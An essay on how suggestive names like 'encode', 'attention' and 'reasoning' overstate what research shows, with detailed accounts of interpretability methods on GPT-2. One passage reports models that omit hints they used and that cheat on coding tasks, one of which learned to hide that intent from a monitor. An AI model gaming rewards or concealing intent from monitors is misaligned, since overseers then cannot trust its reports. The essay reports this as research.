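A single verb, such as "encode" or "process", often stands in for a missing step in an explanation of a mechanism. Craver calls such words filler terms. They are harmless unless researchers forget that the words mark a gap and think they understand the step.

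The sentence "the hippocampus encodes memories" could mean that activity in the hippocampus during learning predicts what people later remember, that damage there prevents new memories from forming, or that connections between its cells change in a way that stores the memory. The word "encodes" fits all three claims, but evidence for one may not support the others.

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), John Krakauer and colleagues similarly object to verbs used to connect neurons to behaviour, such as "generates" and "underlies". An experimenter who says that a circuit "generates" an action may have shown only that the animal acts when the circuit is stimulated. They argue that to learn how the circuit produces the action, researchers first need a careful account of the behaviour, including the problem the animal is solving.

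Mechanistic language is widespread in neuroscience. Ross and Bassett (2024), in *Causation in neuroscience*, describe "mechanism" as one of the causal concepts that neuroscientists use most often. Some evidence comes from a text search of 2.2 million neuroscience papers published between 1990 and 2021, which found typical explanatory phrases, such as "activity controls", in about a fifth of them. Mechanistic phrases were by far the most common. Phrases typical of explanations based on a system's dynamics and of those based on a network's layout each appeared in just over 30,000 papers, about two-thirds of which also used mechanistic phrases.

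These figures count papers by their wording, and a single passing use was enough for a paper to count. The search could not distinguish a worked-out mechanism from a figure of speech, and it missed explanations that used other words. Still, the overlap between vocabularies suggests that authors often use mechanistic phrases alongside other kinds of explanation.

### Does neuroscience make a bad explanation more persuasive?

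Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested this in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). One of their 18 items concerned the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact that they know themselves. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some participants read versions that also attributed the effect to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which added nothing to either explanation.

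The 81 novices rated the explanations from −3 to 3. Irrelevant neuroscience raised their average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16 but hardly changed their average for good ones, which went from 0.86 to 0.90. It also raised the ratings that 22 neuroscience students gave to bad explanations. It did not raise the 48 experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

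Later experiments found a smaller effect. Across 60 experiments with non-experts, with 13,088 observations in total, adding neuroscience to an explanation raised its rating by 0.25 standard deviations on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). If ratings follow a bell curve, this would move an average explanation above about 60 per cent of those without neuroscience. The true effect may be smaller, since some small studies with null results seem to be missing from the literature.

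The effect also depended on what people were asked. With outliers removed, and counting only experiments in which each person saw one version, neuroscience raised ratings of satisfaction, quality and understanding by 0.28 standard deviations, but raised agreement with the explanation by only 0.09.

Words seem to matter more than pictures. An early report suggested that a brain image makes an article more credible, but Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. When their results were combined with the original data, the image raised ratings by an average of just 0.07 points on a four-point scale. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* compared text and pictures directly and found that irrelevant neuroscience text raised ratings, while adding a picture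 made no further difference.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* that irrelevant neuroscience mainly impresses people with less expertise. But among their 430 online participants, they found no clear evidence that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. In their classroom version, which used only the curse-of-knowledge item, adding neuroscience lowered students' average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2.

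Perhaps more worrying, the quality of an explanation mattered little. In the online study, good explanations averaged 0.89 and mere restatements 0.20, on a scale from −3 to 3. Even some of the experts gave restatements two or three points. The problem is not confined to neuroscience. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people prefer explanations with an added label even if the label explains nothing.

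These experiments show that a feeling of understanding is poor evidence that an explanation contains a mechanism. They measured reactions to short paragraphs, mostly among laypeople, so they do not show that neuroscientists misread their own data because of a word.

### Wishful names in machine learning

Programmers can create the same problem when they name parts of a program. The computer scientist Drew McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, McDermott imagines a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". The researcher thereby assumes what still has to be demonstrated, and the name may mislead the researcher more than anyone else. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone would still believe that it implements some part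 of understanding.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, uses "suggestive definition" to mean a technical term whose everyday meaning implies more than the author has shown. Their examples include "curiosity" and "fear". In some systems, "curiosity" is an extra reward proportional to the program's error in predicting what it will observe next. This reward often encourages useful exploration. But in a 2018 experiment by Yuri Burda and colleagues, a virtual television that showed unpredictable images distracted such a program from exploring a maze. This failure is easy to foresee from the definition, but someone who knew only the word "curiosity" might expect the program to get bored of the television eventually.

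The word "mechanistic" can mislead in the same way. Probing means training a small classifier to read a property from a network's activity. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) points out that researchers now often classify probing as mechanistic interpretability, although it existed long before that field did. The new label does not change what probing results show.

### Is attention an explanation?

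"Attention" is the best-studied case. In the text classifiers at the centre of the dispute, a network produces an internal code hᵢ for each word and a learned score sᵢ. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the codes:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

The network computes its answer from the average, c. Because αᵢ is called an attention weight, readers may assume that the words with the largest weights led to the answer. Researchers often displayed the weights as coloured highlights over the text and presented them as explanations.

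Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). In the recurrent networks they tested, attention weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the answer changed when they removed the word. They could also often find very different weights that left the answer almost unchanged.

A model's attention weights can change without changing its output. Suppose the codes for three words in a film review contribute 3, 3 and −1 to its score before weighting. With attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is 2.6. Swapping the first two weights moves most of the attention to a different word, but the total is still 2.6. Two words can easily have similar codes in a recurrent network, because each code also contains information from neighbouring words.

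Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They argued that a trained network computes its weights from the text, so replacing the weights for one review at a time does not produce a working alternative model. They also found that on some datasets, networks that weighted every word equally did about as well as those with learned weights, which makes those datasets a poor test of whether attention explains anything.

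Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to give nearly the same answers as the originals with different attention weights. They compared the two sets of weights by supplying each to a simpler classifier that considered every word in isolation. The classifier did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, and much worse with the imitations' weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words were useful. This did not make them the only explanation of an answer, and Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that whether they count as an explanation depends on what a user needs from one. Both papers treat the importance of a highlighted word as something to test, though the name "attention" had made testing seem unnecessary.

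### The dispute over "reasoning"

Researchers are now having a similar argument about the text that many language models write before they answer. This text improves accuracy on many tasks, and developers usually call it "reasoning" or a "chain of thought". In a common form of training, the model receives a reward for a correct final answer, whatever the intermediate text contains. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that names such as "reasoning trace" give users false confidence that the text shows how the model reached its answer. They prefer the neutral term "derivational trace".

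Their clearest evidence comes from transformers trained to find paths through mazes. The training data included a record of each step taken by A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of squares to explore and repeatedly picks the most promising one. A* follows exact rules, so a program can check whether the steps a model writes are valid. The validity of the steps was only loosely related to whether the final path was correct.

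The researchers then trained models on records swapped between mazes, so that the steps had nothing to do with the maze being solved. Models trained entirely on swapped records were still highly accurate, and some did better than those trained on correct records. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed swapped and correct records. The length of a trace was also a poor guide to a maze's difficulty. After training on complex mazes, a model often wrote extremely long traces for an empty grid, which A* can solve almost at once.

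These were specialised models, and one model's success with irrelevant text does not prove that another ignores relevant text. But Kambhampati's group similarly found that Llama and Qwen language models did better at question answering after training on incorrect steps followed by correct answers than after training on correct steps.

Kambhampati and colleagues also criticise the developers of DeepSeek's R1 for treating the word "aha" in its output as a sign of sudden insight. They argue that the model has no internal state of the kind that changes when a person has an insight, and that the only change to its input after "aha" is the word itself. The second argument is less convincing, because the activity that produced the word might have registered an error in the earlier text. The word alone doesn't show whether this happened, but researchers could look for it in that activity.

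There is good reason to think that the text sometimes helps the model reach its answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive operations it can perform before producing the next word. Writing down an intermediate result lets it use that result in later steps. Tomek Korbak and colleagues use this to argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that models need the text as working memory for some difficult tasks, so reading it can help catch misbehaviour. But intermediate text can also help without carrying any information. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to solve certain problems by first writing a row of dots, which gave them extra positions at which to compute.

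Interventions can show how far the text a model writes before answering reflects what produced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and selected cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and R1 in 39 per cent. Tamera Lanham and colleagues had earlier cut the text short or inserted mistakes into it. These changes often altered the answer on some tasks but rarely on others, so how well the word "reasoning" describes the text depends on the task.

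*Beyond Semantics* (2025) concludes that it is unwise to rely on the text for safety monitoring without more than circumstantial evidence that the text corresponds to the model's internal computations. But a monitor can be useful even if the text only predicts misbehaviour. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitor that read a model's intermediate text caught 95 per cent of two kinds of cheating on coding tasks, compared with 60 per cent for one that saw only the model's actions. When they penalised the model for text that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without revealing that intention.

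Ordinary users may not be able to use the text even as an indicator. In another study by Kambhampati's group, people who could not check an answer themselves trusted it more when they saw the intermediate text or a summary of it, whether or not the answer was right.

### Replacing the word with a symbol

Without suggestive names, researchers would lose metaphors that can suggest good experiments, and a paper full of labels like G0034 would be almost unreadable. The name "attention" led researchers to check whether translation systems gave the most weight to the source words they were translating, and the systems often did. Neutral names can guide research too. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced "gene" in 1909 as a word free of any hypothesis about what genes were made of, and biologists spent the next half-century working that out.

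Some mechanisms are named for behaviour that anyone can measure. An induction head is a component of a transformer that helps continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" has just appeared again, the head puts most of its attention weight on the earlier "B" and makes "B" more likely to come next. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in 2022 with repeated strings of random tokens, so the meaning of the text could not help. The test would be the same if the component were called "G0034". But it does not show that the head performs induction in the philosopher's sense of inferring general rules from examples.

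McDermott's remedy therefore works well as a test, even for researchers who keep the familiar name. They replace the word with a neutral symbol, write down only the operations or measurements that define it, and list the predictions that still follow. If D is whatever in opium causes sleep, the only prediction left is that opium causes sleep, which is the fact that needed explaining. If a model writes text R before its answer, we can still predict that preventing it from writing R will often lower its accuracy, but not that a correct answer will follow from valid steps or that a reader of R will be able to spot a wrong answer.

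The same exercise can show that a disagreement is partly about words. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) notes that some people call language models intelligent because of their performance, while others deny it because of weaknesses in planning or efficiency. Nguyen suggests that separate terms for these aspects would make the debate more precise. Two people who disagree about "intelligence" may then find that they expect the same results from every experiment.

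Like Balmer's formula, a term can pass this test without naming a mechanism. The definition of an induction head specifies what the component does, but not how the network's weights make it do so.

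## What evidence shows a mechanism inside a neural network?

Researchers can record every number inside a neural network and change any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Most experiments on a network's internals still don't show a mechanism, though the name "mechanistic interpretability" suggests that they do. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four meanings of the word "mechanistic". The strictest covers only research that identifies the causes inside a network that turn an input into an output. A broader one covers any description of the network's internals. The word can also refer to a particular community of researchers, many of whom came from AI safety, or to all interpretability research. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect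 an image classifier's answer.

The label therefore says little about what a study has shown. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate several claims that researchers on brains and on networks often run together. From the weakest to the strongest, they are:

1. Some information is present in the system's activity.
2. The system uses that information.
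3. A particular part matters to the behaviour.
4. That part performs a stated operation.
5. The operations depend on one another in a stated way.

Hu and colleagues expect researchers to go through this sequence repeatedly. For instance, learning how the operations fit together may show that single neurons were the wrong parts to study.

### A circuit for choosing a name

One of the best-studied circuits is in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2. The correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", and *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigates how the model produces it.

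GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head uses attention weights to bring information from the words so far to the current position. The MLP then processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "Mary" and "John". It averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. GPT-2 gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences. The result depends on the test, however, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent on its own prompts.

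The proposed circuit has 26 of the 144 heads. Together they find the names in the sentence, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the other:

- Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John" and pass on the position of the first. Induction heads supply the same information by another route, with help from Previous Token Heads.
- Four S-Inhibition Heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention on "John", the subject.
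- Three Name Mover Heads then put most of their attention on "Mary" and copy the name to the output.
- Two Negative Name Mover Heads push against the right answer, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.
- Eight Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying if the main ones stop working.

### Is the information there, and does the network use it?

The simplest test is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as which name came first in a sentence, from the network's activity. If the probe works on new sentences, the activity contains that information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests. A probe may accurately predict refusals from one layer's activity, but that activity may not cause them, because something in an earlier layer could affect both.

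Some of the information that a probe could read from GPT-2 has no effect on its output. Each MLP has 3,072 hidden units but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so changes to its hidden activity along at least 2,304 dimensions never reach the rest of the network. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found such a direction in layer 8. Activity along it clearly differs depending on which name comes first in the prompt, but changing that activity cannot alter the output.

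Hu and colleagues cite a similar finding in brains. In a 2018 study, Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues could decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the objects. Even where it did, researchers would need to intervene on the activity to show that the brain uses the information.

### What removing a part can show

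Ablation means disabling part of a network to see how its behavior changes. The crudest way is to set the part's output to zero, but later parts may rely on its usual level of activity, so this can cause damage unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues instead replaced an attention head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is which but keeps the information that a name belongs there. If performance then falls, the head matters to the task, at least for these sentences and this replacement.

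A head may matter even if ablating it does not reduce performance. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over. They suspect that GPT-2 learned this redundancy from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, but did not test this. Later work by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, which Hu and colleagues cite, found that the amount of such "self-repair" varies between inputs.

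Ablation can also make a part seem more important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' singing, yet birds with permanent damage to that region soon recovered their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream regions that could work without the silenced region after they adjusted. An experimenter who only silenced the region suddenly would have concluded that it was essential for singing.

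### From cause to role

Activation patching replaces the activity of one part of a network with that part's activity on a different input. Suppose a network completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher records one part's activity on the first prompt and inserts it while the network runs on the second. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the part probably carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. This is more specific than the result of an ablation, which might damage the answer for many different reasons. But it doesn't show what the part does. The part might store the city, recognise the landmark or pass on a result from elsewhere in the network.

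Wang and colleagues developed a version called path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later parts of the network. Working backwards from the answer, they first found the heads that directly affect it, then the heads that affect where those heads attend, and so on.

The researchers then tested whether the Name Mover heads copy whatever name they attend to. They calculated what each head would output if it put all its attention on a single name. That name was among the head's top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

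Wang and colleagues also tested whether the Duplicate Token and induction heads pass on the repeated name itself or only its position. They patched in the heads' output from sentences that gave the opposite position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did. Output from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. The heads therefore pass on mainly the position. This result is good evidence for the heads' role because the hypothesis predicts both that changing the position has a large effect and that changing the name does not. Wang and colleagues did not establish how the Duplicate Token Heads detect a repetition, and they say they do not understand what determines the attention of the S-Inhibition Heads.

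We can know what each part does without knowing how the parts depend on one another. Before a mouse makes a delayed movement, neurons in the motor cortex on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. In an experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, and its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the animal had to move. Either side can therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other, which recordings alone would not have revealed.

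Path patching gave similar evidence about GPT-2. When Wang and colleagues blocked only the route from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers' attention, the Name Movers put more attention on the first "John" and less on "Mary". The S-Inhibition Heads therefore work at least partly through the Name Movers.

### How much does the circuit explain?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a circuit causally necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and causally sufficient if the circuit alone can reproduce it. Wang and colleagues tested for something close to sufficiency, which they called faithfulness. If F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model and F(C) is the average when every head outside the circuit is ablated, the gap is

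|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

This is 13 per cent of 3.56, so the circuit preserved 87 per cent of the performance. However, the MLPs were still running. GPT-2 could still do the task with almost any single MLP removed, but not with every MLP after the first layer removed, so the 26 heads are not sufficient by themselves.

The 87 per cent figure does not mean that the researchers had found 87 per cent of the mechanism. A smaller circuit without the backup or negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so it would be the better account if judged by faithfulness alone, even though the missing heads affect the answer.

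Redundancy makes this possible. Suppose a network has two identical parts and either is enough for the task. A circuit that contains only one of them will be perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes that part from both the circuit and the full network, the circuit will fail and the network will carry on. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness. For any set of heads K, removing K should have about the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model:

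|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

The gap was small when the researchers removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one kind. But when they built sets one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap most, it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). These sets usually mixed several kinds of head in ways the researchers could not interpret.

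The account did make a successful prediction. If GPT-2 chooses a name by ruling out the repeated one, then repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the mention of John's gift, and GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence was about John, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the increase. This is good evidence that GPT-2 relies on repetition, but weaker evidence about the particular heads, because someone who had guessed the strategy from GPT-2's answers could have made the same prediction.

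Later studies suggest that a circuit's general procedure is better established than its exact list of parts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites work by Joseph Miller and colleagues showing that faithfulness scores depend on the method of ablation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuits one automatic method finds change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts. Hu and colleagues point to studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, even when different components carried it out. But in a preliminary look at the next larger GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads directly affecting the answer did not attend to the two names, which suggests a more complicated procedure.

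### A successful patch that misleads

Patching a whole head or layer is often too coarse, because the information of interest may occupy only one direction in its activity. Researchers therefore also patch single directions. If a is the activity on one input, b is the activity on another and v is a direction of length 1, patching from a into b gives

b + (v·a − v·b)v

Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can produce the expected change in behaviour through a pathway the network does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number it receives. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so an input of 3 produces hidden activity of (3, 0, 3) and an output of 3. The first unit has no connection to the output and the second is always zero, so only the third contributes to the output.

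Patching from an input of 5, whose activity is (5, 0, 5), along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the activity to (4, 1, 3). The output is then 2 × 1 + 3, or 5, exactly as if the patch had replaced the input, although the third unit, which carries the input, is unchanged. The first unit's activity differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second unit, which is normally inactive but can affect the output.

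The same thing happened in GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues searched for directions that, when patched, changed the output as if the two names had swapped places. They looked in the residual stream after layer 8, which carries the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads, and in the MLP of layer 8, which seemed to contribute little to the task. The table shows how much each patch reduced GPT-2's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100 per cent removes the preference, a larger one reverses it, and a negative figure means the preference grew.

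| Activity patched | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Along the same direction, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activity at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of each direction is the part that cannot affect the output, in the case of the MLP, or the Name Movers' attention, in the case of the residual stream. Removing this part made little difference in the residual stream but eliminated most of the effect in the MLP. Replacing all the MLP's activity also did not reduce the preference at all. The residual-stream direction was close to the one that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention, so it probably carries the signal, while the MLP patch mostly created a new route. Ordinary held-out testing would not have revealed this difference, because Makelov and colleagues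 had already evaluated both directions on sentences with new names, objects and wording.

The researchers found the same problem with factual recall in a larger GPT-2. A patch along one direction could change the city in which the model placed a landmark, but the effect vanished when the patch left out the disconnected part. This may explain why researchers can successfully edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

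*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. It attributes the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The objection has some force for the three-unit network, since Makelov and colleagues themselves note that describing its hidden layer with different axes would make the misleading direction the genuine one. In GPT-2, a similar redescription would have to mix activity from separate components, so the gap between 46.7 and 13.5 per cent is harder to dismiss this way.

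### Features that depend on the size of the dictionary

Patching a direction requires knowing which direction to patch. Single neurons are often a poor guide, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders offer an alternative. They rewrite a network's activity x as a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then try to reconstruct x from the list:

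f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The function σ sets weak or negative values to zero, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where S(f) is a penalty for using many features at once. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name.

A low reconstruction error shows that the features describe the activity compactly. If changing a feature's strength changes the output as expected, the feature matters to the output. But neither result shows that these features are the network's own building blocks, because a different set might pass both tests equally well.

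Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether autoencoders of different sizes find the same features. They used eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features, trained on the residual stream in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest, 657 (43 per cent) had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". The percentage depends on how similar two features' directions must be to count as a match. Adding unmatched features to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information.

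A larger autoencoder does not solve the problem, because the penalty is lower when features are combined. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could use six features and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger one could use nine features, one for each combination, and activate only one. The penalty therefore favours the nine combined features, even though the six separate ones are more basic.

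To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of such components, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The second autoencoder captured only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the split was incomplete.

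Leask and colleagues studied only two language models, and they recommend choosing an autoencoder size that suits the task. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there is a single correct set of features. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without singling out one level as the true one, and a network might likewise have useful descriptions at several levels. That possibility is a good reason to keep using autoencoders, but it also means that finding an "Einstein" feature is not evidence that Einstein is a basic unit in the network. Claims about groups of features may be safer. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different individual features but reproducible subspaces, which are sets of directions taken together.

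### The cost of searching for every circuit

ACDC, a well-known method for finding circuits automatically, tests a network's connections one at a time and removes each one that makes little difference to the output. The remaining connections form a circuit that can roughly reproduce the behaviour when the removed connections carry whatever replacement values the researchers chose. But if either of two connections is enough to produce the behaviour, ACDC will remove the one it tests first and keep the other, so the circuit won't show that the network had a backup.

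Removing parts from a normal run and restoring them in a disrupted run helps distinguish parts that are interchangeable from parts that are both necessary. If two parts are interchangeable, removing one changes nothing, but restoring either one brings the answer back. If both are necessary, the network no longer produces the answer when either one is removed, and restoring only one does not bring it back. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines the two tests to make this distinction.

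When researchers can only switch parts on and off, no shortcut finds the smallest working circuit in every network. For example, a network with 20 parts might work with any 11 of them, fail with any nine, and work with exactly one set of ten. To find that set, a researcher may have to test nearly all 184,756 sets of ten, because each failure rules out only the set tested. A similar network with 40 parts would have about 138 billion sets of 20.

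Finding a circuit in a neural network can be hard even when all the weights are known. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of this search are intractable even for simple feedforward networks. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no algorithm can solve every case of these versions in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. For many versions, even finding an approximate answer is intractable.

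These proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier. Some more limited searches, such as the methods in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), also offer provable guarantees about the circuits they find. But for most published circuits, failing to find an alternative is only weak evidence that none exists. An exhaustive check of the name circuit's completeness would require testing every subset of its 26 heads, or about 67 million sets. The random samples suggested that the circuit was complete, and only the targeted search showed that it was not.

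### An audit of causal claims

To argue that a circuit or feature causes a behaviour, researchers need assumptions that rule out other explanations. Patching, for example, requires the assumption that the patch does not activate a normally dormant pathway. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call these identification assumptions and want papers to state them. They audited ten interpretability papers, including those on the name circuit and misleading patches. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it, and another three did so in part. The other two were about how validation can fail.

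Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and one person classified them, so the results do not show how common the problem is. In an extension to 30 papers, two people classified each paper from its title, abstract and basic publication details. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted a validation score for them. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers made that substitution, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. They also emphasise that none of the 30 had a section on identification assumptions, but an abstract is unlikely to show whether a paper has one.

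The audit is somewhat hard on the study of the name circuit. It counts the paper among the five that fully made the substitution and describes it as patching 10 heads, when the circuit has 26. Wang and colleagues also reported that their circuit failed its most demanding completeness test, which readers need to know to question the 87 per cent figure. But they did not say what would have to be true for that figure to favour their circuit over the smaller one that scored better.

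## What do these methods find when the answer is already known?

Nobody knows exactly how GPT-2 chooses a name or how the visual cortex recognises a face, so researchers can't check a proposed mechanism against the right answer. But they can test their methods on systems they already understand, and on networks that have learned nothing. If a method gives misleading results there, an equally plausible result from a brain or a language model deserves less trust.

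### A microprocessor treated as a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard tools of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed its silicon under a microscope and mapped how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation built from this map can run the original games and show the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

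Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. For example, an adder adds the numbers in two small stores called registers. The adder is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience's methods would lead researchers towards this explanation.

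They began with lesions, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference. For 1,560 it stopped all three games, for 200 it stopped two, and for 186 it stopped only one. Some of those 186 are necessary for starting only Donkey Kong, but they do something much more general, such as helping to add two digits, so a neuroscientist who called them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misdescribing them. Suppose that only Donkey Kong's opening code uses a certain instruction. Breaking a transistor that this instruction needs would stop only Donkey Kong, but with a different set of games, breaking the same transistor might stop only Pac-Man.

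Jonas and Kording measured tuning by counting each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotting a transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors had clear tuning curves, much like neurons that respond most to a certain brightness. Yet none of the five examples they present has a direct role in setting brightness. The curves probably arose because the screen's brightness and the chip's operations both change between stages of a game.

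An algorithm for finding cell types from the wiring diagram sorted the transistors in one region into several types, although physically there is only one. The groups had some meaning, since one contained the transistors that hold data from one step to the next. Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another region's future activity. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic. But in the game Pitfall, it failed to detect the accumulator's effect on the registers.

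Finally, they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals matter to the chip, but someone who discovered them would still not know that it carries out instructions. None of the methods revealed how transistors form gates, gates form adders, and adders help carry out instructions, and neither does running the simulation, even though it is a perfect digital twin of the chip.

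An obvious objection is that brains differ from chips. Neurons are noisy and work in parallel, each has far more inputs than a transistor, and they evolved rather than being designed. Jonas and Kording accept this but reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it has one type of transistor and no randomness, and an experimenter can record or change anything in it.

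This result is good evidence that more data alone will not explain the brain, because Jonas and Kording had all the data there was. It is weaker evidence against the individual methods. They studied only the start of three games, with no player, and did not follow up their findings as a laboratory would. They themselves suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, and that anyone who suspected it contained an adder could have looked for one. They also knew how the chip worked when they judged the results, and did not test how much a newcomer could learn about it.

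### Orbits without gravity

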